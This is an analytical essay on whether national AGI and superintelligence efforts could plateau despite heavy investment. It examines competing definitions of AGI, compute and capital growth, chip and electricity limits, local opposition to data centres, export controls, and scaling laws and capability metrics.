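# Whether every national effort to build AGI or superintelligence could fall short despite heavy spending on money and talent

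## What the claim says and what would count as failure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI more capable than large organisations of humans across a very broad range of tasks. Governments and the companies they back are spending heavily to build one or both. A national effort here means a country's state programmes together with the private laboratories it hosts and supports. One example is the American Stargate initiative, an investment in AI infrastructure that Donald Trump presented in January 2025 alongside the leaders of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as saying at the press conference that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow.

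All of these efforts could still end in steady improvement and no AGI. The argument for that possibility has a short form:

1. National efforts try to reach AGI mainly by adding money, which buys computing power and data, and by adding researchers.
2. These inputs have diminishing returns: each further unit yields less additional progress than the one before.
3. Therefore all the efforts may yield only incremental advances, and none may reach AGI.

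Diminishing returns alone do not establish the argument's conclusion. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds one point to a model's ability, and that AGI is five points away. If the first point takes 9 extra units of computing power, the fifth takes 90,000. Yet a country whose computing power grew tenfold every year would still reach AGI in five years. If its computing power doubled every year, it would take almost seventeen years. If growth stopped after the second point, the country would remain three points short.

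So the argument has to assume that growth in the inputs will become too slow before AI has covered the remaining distance. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe two opposing trends. AI's contribution to research speeds up progress, but each further step takes more effort, which slows it down. They think nobody can yet measure the net effect reliably. The argument also assumes that no new training method makes up for the slower growth in inputs, and that the slowdown affects every country, since a single success anywhere would refute the argument.

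"Incremental" progress doesn't rule out AGI, because small steps can add up to it. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's efficiency gains to the combined effect of many small changes, with few breakthroughs among them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find the turning point afterwards, according to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. The claim therefore has to mean a plateau, a long period in which AI stays below AGI, or improves too slowly to reach it, despite continued effort.

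### Two definitions and a test case

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, a lower standard than matching a skilled human. Their ASI must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, which rules out systems that excel in one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

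*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A model without that ability can score at most 90% overall.

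Whether an effort has failed can depend on the definition chosen, as the reception of GPT-6 Astra showed. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test.

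ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its staff ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, where the player has to work out the goal. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7% in a standard set-up, where Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize nonetheless wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

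A government that had put its whole budget into Astra would have succeeded by Huang's account but not, or not yet, by ARC Prize's. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came with the first large language models, which could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On that view, any country with a competent chatbot has already reached AGI, and the claim that every effort could fail is false.

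### The objection that AGI is no target

Hanna and Bender go further, calling AGI a vague signifier and arguing that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the people who say they are building it. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he had no short definition. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. If the term has no particular meaning, no effort can succeed or fail at building AGI, and it is more useful to ask who gains from the promise of it.

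They have a strong case about the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a definition which gives both "yes" and "no" for the same system is worse than immature, and that more evidence about capabilities will not settle what the term means. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an extremely vaguely defined term shortly before the Astra release, as 吴 recounts. The vagueness also mattered contractually for a time. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a clause that AGI would trigger, and the companies have since replaced it with a fixed term, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

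But a question that uses a vague word can still be meaningful. Once somebody fixes a definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, a system either meets it or falls short by a measurable amount. Confusion over definitions also explains only part of the dispute. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found substantial disagreement even among people who share a definition and look at the same data. The objection still raises a practical worry, because a government that does not want to admit failure can choose an easier definition.

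### Four outcomes that people run together

Even under one fixed definition, people use "failure" for four different things.

**No AGI by a stated date** is the weakest version of the claim. If an effort promised AGI by 2030 and delivers it in 2036, the delay may matter a great deal to its lenders, but it is little evidence about whether AGI is possible. Sarma and colleagues add that a forecaster may have any of three events in mind: the capability first exists in a laboratory, organisations put it to use, or its effects show up in the economy. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. Failure here refers to the first event, the capability itself.

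**No AGI by the present method** would be more serious. Developers currently pretrain a large model on human data, train it further on chosen tasks, let it use more computation on hard questions and give it software tools. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this method, or an extension of it, can reach AGI. If it cannot, countries that invested in it would have to wait for a different one, though some of their chips might still be useful.

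In the **AGI without ASI** outcome, the efforts reach human level and stop there. Genewein and colleagues think this is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems. Operators can copy a digital system exactly, run it faster and let thousands of copies share what each has learned, so one human-level system soon becomes a large workforce. Limited computing power could still cap progress. Stopping at AGI would disappoint anyone who had paid for superintelligence, but it would be an enormous success by most economic standards.

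**No AGI ever** is a much stronger claim. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that some commentators, including Dettmers, deny that anyone could reach AGI. Establishing this would require showing that there is a barrier no method or budget could overcome. Disappointing returns on a few decades of spending could not show that such a barrier exists.

The claim is that every national effort may fall short because a plateau could outlast the present efforts, whether or not later ones succeed. This is a stronger claim than that they will miss their target dates, but far weaker than that AGI or superintelligence is impossible. Sarma and colleagues list conditions that could cause such stagnation (a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash, regulation) but do not develop the scenario.

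### How to measure inputs and progress

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new technique lets a developer match last year's model with a third of the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run pace at about threefold a year and cite a recent estimate of sixfold.

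Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that doubles its chips and triples its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate the field's yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth factors for computation per dollar (1.5), investment in hardware (2.5) and algorithmic efficiency (3).

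1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to ten. If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5, so a budget freeze would not immediately stop effective compute from growing. The figure is rough, since using the sixfold estimate for algorithms raises the product to 22.5.

Elasticity is the percentage by which an output grows when an input grows by one percent. A constant elasticity below one means diminishing returns. For example, if research output has a constant elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the number of researchers, one percent more researchers yield about half a percent more output, twice as many yield about 41% more, and a laboratory needs four times the staff to double its output.

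The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general capability. The research organisation Epoch AI built it because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, tend to saturate within one to three years: the best models approach full marks, and the test can no longer tell them apart. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who place models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

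score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steep it is for a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model three units above scores 95%, so further gains hardly show on that test but still show on a harder one. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI rescaled the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150. A model at 160 would be ahead of GPT-5 by half the gap between those two models. Ho and colleagues admit that reducing ability to one number is a simplification.

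A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and is inconsistent on the rest, so the figure does not mean it can do any two-hour job. The figure also depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. For GPT-6, 虎嗅网 gives 12 hours at 50% success and only 70 minutes at 80%. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

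The same progress can look incremental or explosive, depending on which of these scales is used. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, in a roughly straight line. By their conversion, a gain of that size multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

### The starting point in late 2026

The best models of late 2026 are very strong where someone can check the answer, and much weaker in long, loosely specified work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, against 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which sets complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office routines. The weak scores have been rising fast. OpenAI's previous model scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, and the best ARC-AGI-3 score among the leading models of spring 2026 was 0.43%, according to ddxgz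 in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Genewein and colleagues also list among AI's achievements a proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own fell behind on the rent, granted leave to whoever asked and lost $62,000 in four months, according to 虎嗅网. Incremental advances would build on systems that already do some work few humans can do but still cannot run a small shop.

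## What nations are spending and how long the spending can grow

Most of the money behind AI is private and American. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta put more than $210 billion into buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, far more than any government's AI programme, with most of it going to data centres and the machines inside them.

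### Who is trying to build AGI

OpenAI's charter names AGI as the company's purpose, and Meta called its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, but the largest spenders give their investors more ordinary reasons. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when presenting quarterly results, and in October 2026 the count was zero at both Amazon and Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked about cloud computing, which he thinks could bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. A good part of the $730 billion is therefore a bet on demand for AI services. That spending could continue without any belief in AGI as long as customers paid.

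In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a stricter standard than matching skilled humans. The commission wanted multi-year federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so even this plan would have relied on the private sector. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order a year later, is narrower and directs the Department of Energy to build AI tools for scientific research.

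China's government puts more weight on the use of AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese developers compete on several other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. Some Chinese companies do name superintelligence as a goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that the company was working towards it. Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, while Google spent nearly that much in the three months from July to September 2026.

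The European Union plans to build seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The four American companies spend that much in about two weeks. EUbusiness reports that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and concentrating on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics. This proposal aims to get AI widely used, and AGI would be at most a by-product.

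Smaller efforts vary widely. India's cabinet approved about $1.25 billion over five years in 2024, largely to give researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips. South Korea aims to keep up with the leaders. In 2025 it chose five teams to build national models and asked them to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best models. The United Arab Emirates is hosting part of the American effort by building a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners, including OpenAI.

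*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of the limits of national AI capability, notes that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. A small country that did this would still have an old model, and the study concludes that falling costs are not enough to support the strong case for national self-sufficiency. In practice, the claim that every national effort could fall short is mostly about a handful of American laboratories and a few Chinese ones.

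### From capital to usable computing power

A company first raises capital from profits, lenders or new shareholders. It orders chips from a designer such as Nvidia, whose manufacturer makes the processors and packages them with fast memory. Meanwhile, a developer finds a site, gets permission to build and arranges a supply of electricity. The money becomes usable computing power only when the chips, building and electricity are in the same place, so the slowest of the three determines when it is ready. Microsoft had the money, but Fitzgerald reports that it cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

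*Sovereign by necessity* calls a cluster of 100,000 AI chips the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. At Google, about 65% of infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment with a useful life of six years, and the rest went on data centres that last between seven and forty years. A company that keeps its budget flat will therefore be buying only replacements after about six years, though each will be faster than the machine it replaces.

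Laboratories then divide the computing power between serving customers, running experiments and training the models they release. The final training run uses only a small part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million, and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. *Sovereign by necessity* gives a narrower projection of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final run, in hardware and energy, has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The computing power used in the largest runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year, because computation gets cheaper each year.

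If a training run costs $500 million in 2026 and the cost keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, a run in 2030 will cost about $75 billion. A rich company could pay that once, but experiments need far more computing power than the final run does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one of its calculations that the final run is a tenth of a laboratory's research computing. On that assumption, the laboratory's research computing alone would cost around $750 billion in 2030, as much as all four technology companies together are investing in 2026.

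Capital spending leads to a similar conclusion. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and that their spending has grown by about 70% a year since then. At that rate it would pass $6 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of the present American economy. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a total of $1 trillion in 2027, which would slow growth to about 37%. Unless AI makes the economy much larger, the 70% pace has to end within a few years, but it is unclear how far growth will fall.

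A chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can be read to mean either that growth in the computing power used for AI training will hold until about 2030 or that it will slow a lot. The report calls growth at current rates technically feasible until about then. At fivefold a year, the largest training runs would use roughly 3,000 times today's computing power by 2030. But the chapter also cites forecasts of 125-fold growth by 2030 without hard limits in energy, chips or data, which is only about 2.6-fold a year over five years.

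### Investors, debt and revenue

Money will probably be the first limit the American effort reaches. Free cash flow is what a company has left from its operations after capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later, and it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. They can still borrow, and Jassy told investors "We can fund this plan". Until now, though, they could pay for most of the growth out of profits, and they have little room left to do so.

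The laboratories have to fill the gap with revenue, which for a long time grew quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to $105 billion. The two companies have since diverged. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, after lowering both the amount and the valuation. It expects to burn $45 billion this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that were cash, it would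 last almost three years at the present rate.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, in the largest stock-market flotation ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its annualised revenue was also about $81 billion at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, more than its current annualised revenue, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered.

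Anthropic's revenue growth may well slow. Its reported revenue rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion three months later, which would be about 2.4-fold growth a year if the pace held. That is still very fast, but revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

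All these revenue figures are imprecise. Companies annualise revenue by extrapolating from a month or a quarter, and their methods differ. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, describes an October correction about as large as the entire revenue of many big software firms. Some of the demand may also be weaker than it looks. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites estimates of more than $800 billion in circular financing, in which suppliers invest in AI companies that then buy from them. It also cites a June 2026 survey by the bank UBS in which 60% of businesses were limiting their AI spending.

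According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies may cut their investment sharply if revenue disappoints, and the fivefold growth in training compute would then slow substantially. This could happen in 2027 or 2028, when many of the commitments fall due. Investors are already nervous. On the day of the OpenAI news, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, although a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before had also unsettled the market.

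Cheaper operation could help lift this ceiling, and Meta expects the cost efficiency of Muse, its personal agent, to improve more than tenfold within a year. A government could also step in, along the lines the commission proposed in 2024. But the four companies already invest on a scale comparable to US defence spending, which is on the order of a trillion dollars a year. A government that took over the bill might keep spending high through a financial crash, though it could not increase that spending tenfold.

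### Chips and electricity

More spending can't buy more AI chips than factories have the capacity to make. Four chip designers already take nearly all the world's supply of advanced packaging and of the memory that AI chips need, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI video. For years AI companies could grow by outbidding other buyers, but so few are left in these two markets that making more AI chips now requires new factories, which take several years to build. The supply of the processors themselves is less constrained because AI took a smaller share of it in 2025, but the industry's move to a newer manufacturing process will probably raise that share considerably.

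*Sovereign by necessity* instead suggests that power, capital and data are replacing chip supply as the limits on frontier computing. Data is a separate problem, since more money does not produce more human writing. The two views are compatible if the tightest limit changes from year to year. For example, when a new plant eases a chip shortage, electricity becomes the limit.

At the prices given above for a 100,000-chip cluster, a trillion dollars of clusters would draw about 40 gigawatts, or roughly 8% of average American electricity use. This is an upper estimate for 2027, because the four companies also spend on buildings, warehouses and sites abroad. Even half of that would be a lot to connect in one year. By comparison, the main American data-centre markets reached 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of it was vacant, according to figures from the property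 firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026).

Electricity shortages seem more likely to delay AI development than to stop it. Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection can generate power on site, as Elon Musk's xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, or build where there is spare power. China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, has much less trouble getting power but much more trouble getting chips.

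### Local opposition

Permission to build data centers has become hard to get in many parts of the United States. Community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to the climate company Relae, which values the 16 projects at $64 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally refused seven and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

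Other counts are higher. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the third quarter alone at about $130 billion, based on a continuous survey of officials, regulatory filings and local news. Heatmap considers this an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which also includes projects that opponents only delayed, counts 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the same organisation counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. There is no settled way of counting these losses yet, and the trends differ too. Heatmap finds that losses are accelerating, while Data Center Watch's total fell by about half from the first quarter to the second.

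Politics is moving against data centres, though. On 3 November 2026 voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. State legislators had filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. New York has since imposed a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very largest kind. Some governments now restrict data centres before any developer has proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

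The cancellations and moratoria have not visibly slowed the growth of computing power so far. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges that they are real but finds that construction starts are still climbing. A developer who loses one site often has others, and many cancelled projects were not due to be built for several years. The effect should appear later, as the shortage of permitted sites reaches projects meant to open in 2028 or 2029. Heatmap finds that about a trillion dollars of planned investment faces sustained local opposition, and that about half of the projects that met a backlash this year were cancelled. Developers could offer towns better terms, pay for their own power plants, or move more of the work abroad, to places such as Abu Dhabi.

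### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has deliberately limited China's computing power by restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to the country. Chinese laboratories got round this in part by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

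The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Business Times article. In early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls in its annual defence bill. So export controls already constrain Chinese AI development. Better Chinese chips or a change of policy in Washington would ease that constraint, but it is hard to predict when either will happen. If the constraint remains, the world's chances of reaching AGI soon will depend even more on American investors.

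### What slower growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill and colleagues set out to calculate how much a slowdown in computing power would delay AI, using METR's time horizon as the measure of progress. Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is experimental compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. The important assumption is that only experiments limit the pace of discovery, so the second equation has no term for researchers.

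If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into steady growth too, at λ/β times that rate. Assume also that training and experimental compute grow in step. Then

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Between 2019 and 2025 both the time horizon and computing power grew at constant rates, and in this model that can only happen if ε is constant. The two growth rates are therefore proportional. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves as well, and a doubling that used to take seven months takes fourteen.

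Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45, which means returns diminish at every step. The time horizon has still grown exponentially because computing power has grown exponentially.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The levelling may partly reflect how Meta trained the larger Llama models, and correcting for this improves the fit. They do not consider the evidence decisive, and two families are too few to make it so.

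Leaving out researchers matters less than one might expect. In a variant that includes them, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year as at OpenAI, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. More seriously, the assumption also rules out AI speeding up its own development without more computing power, so the model's forecasts would no longer hold if that happened.

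Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will reach a time horizon of one month at 50% success in 2033, four years later than if the trend in computing power had continued. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Higher targets are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after spending growth slows.

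So far the time horizon has grown faster than the old trend. If it had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, it would have reached a little over eight hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but GPT-6 reaches about 12. The table applies the proportional rule from that point. It assumes that fivefold yearly growth in computing power produced the seven-month doubling, and counts a working month as 167 hours.

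| Growth in computing power | Doubling time of the time horizon | From 12 hours to one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year (recent trend) | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| 2.6-fold a year (125-fold in five years) | 12 months | 3.7 years |
| 2.2-fold a year (growth rate halved) | 14 months | 4.4 years |
| 1.5-fold a year (budgets frozen, chips still improving) | 28 months | 8.8 years |

The last row is much more pessimistic than Genewein and colleagues' figures, which imply that effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year under a budget freeze. In the model, fewer new chips mean fewer new experiments, so algorithmic progress slows too. With Whitfill and colleagues' λ/β value of 0.95, effective compute would grow only about 2.2-fold a year.

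Even so, the nine years are only a delay, because in this model the financial, electrical and political limits stop AI only if computing power stops growing altogether. For a lasting plateau while computing power keeps growing, each further increase would have to yield a smaller gain than the last, even in proportional terms. The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results could be a first sign of this. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε decline in line with those results, the delay to a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven.

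## What more computing power and data buy

A language model first learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The prediction error, or loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

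A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the resources a developer puts into training. For computing power it has the form

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

L(C) is a model's loss after training with an amount C of computing power. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large C gets because nobody can predict exactly how a person will continue a sentence. The second term is the reducible error. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

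If α = 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the computing power, or about a million times. Even if computing power kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, that would take almost nine years.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent of about this size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The regularity mattered more to the industry than the low exponent, because a laboratory could now use small, cheap runs to predict how well a large one would perform. Their results favoured training very large models on comparatively little text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and the amount of training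 text should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed one four times its size trained with the same computing power.

Unlike the 2020 formula, the 2022 formula includes E, the irreducible error. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, which combine to an α of about 0.15 when computing power is split optimally between the two. Ten times the computing power then cuts the reducible error by about 30%, and halving that error takes about 90 times the computing power. How steeply returns diminish therefore depends a lot on how much of the error counts as irreducible.

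### From prediction error to capability

The loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, which is what governments and companies care about. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step fell in proportion to the reducible error, doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete would take a million times as much computing power with α at 0.05, or 90 times as much with α at 0.15. Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.45 implies that it takes less than five times as much. One likely reason is that much of the loss comes from tokens that hardly matter, such as the choice between two synonyms, while a few tokens determine whether a proof is right.

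The ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, gives a more direct measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate how the index rises with training compute. The relationship is roughly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with a slope of about 6.5:

gain in ECI = 6.5 × ln(C₂ / C₁)

The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so tenfold computing power adds about 15 points. That is nearly as much as the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, although Anthropic also used better algorithms to achieve that gain.

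A straight line here means that each tenfold increase adds as many points as the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the line has stayed close to straight over many orders of magnitude, but data on the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce, and a recent bend would be hard to see. GPT-5 scores 150, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released thirteen months later. If effective compute grew about elevenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues' factors imply, the slope predicts a gain of 17 points over that time. The actual gain of 16 is encouragingly close, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI has not published the computing power behind either model.

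### When equal steps are large steps

A point on the index has no fixed practical value. Under the ECI's formula, each one-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor. Going from 1% to 10% success multiplies the odds by 11, and so does going from 90% to 99%. A mathematician who can check a hundred attempted proofs by computer gains a great deal from the first improvement and only some convenience from the second. A company that wants unattended bookkeeping can't use a model that succeeds 10% of the time, but it may be able to use one that succeeds 99% of the time.

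*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that benchmark scores may only rank models, not show how much better one is than another. If so, we cannot tell from the scores whether progress is speeding up or stalling. That seems right for any single benchmark. Combining many benchmarks helps only if the combined score also predicts something outside those benchmarks.

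Ho and colleagues tried to link their capability scale to METR's time horizon, which measures task length. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. In that formula, equal increases in capability multiply the time horizon by the same factor, so linear growth on the scale corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

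But equal multiples of task length are not always equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier rapid growth came from crossing this range. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to the one METR assumed, so this effect cannot explain the latest gains.

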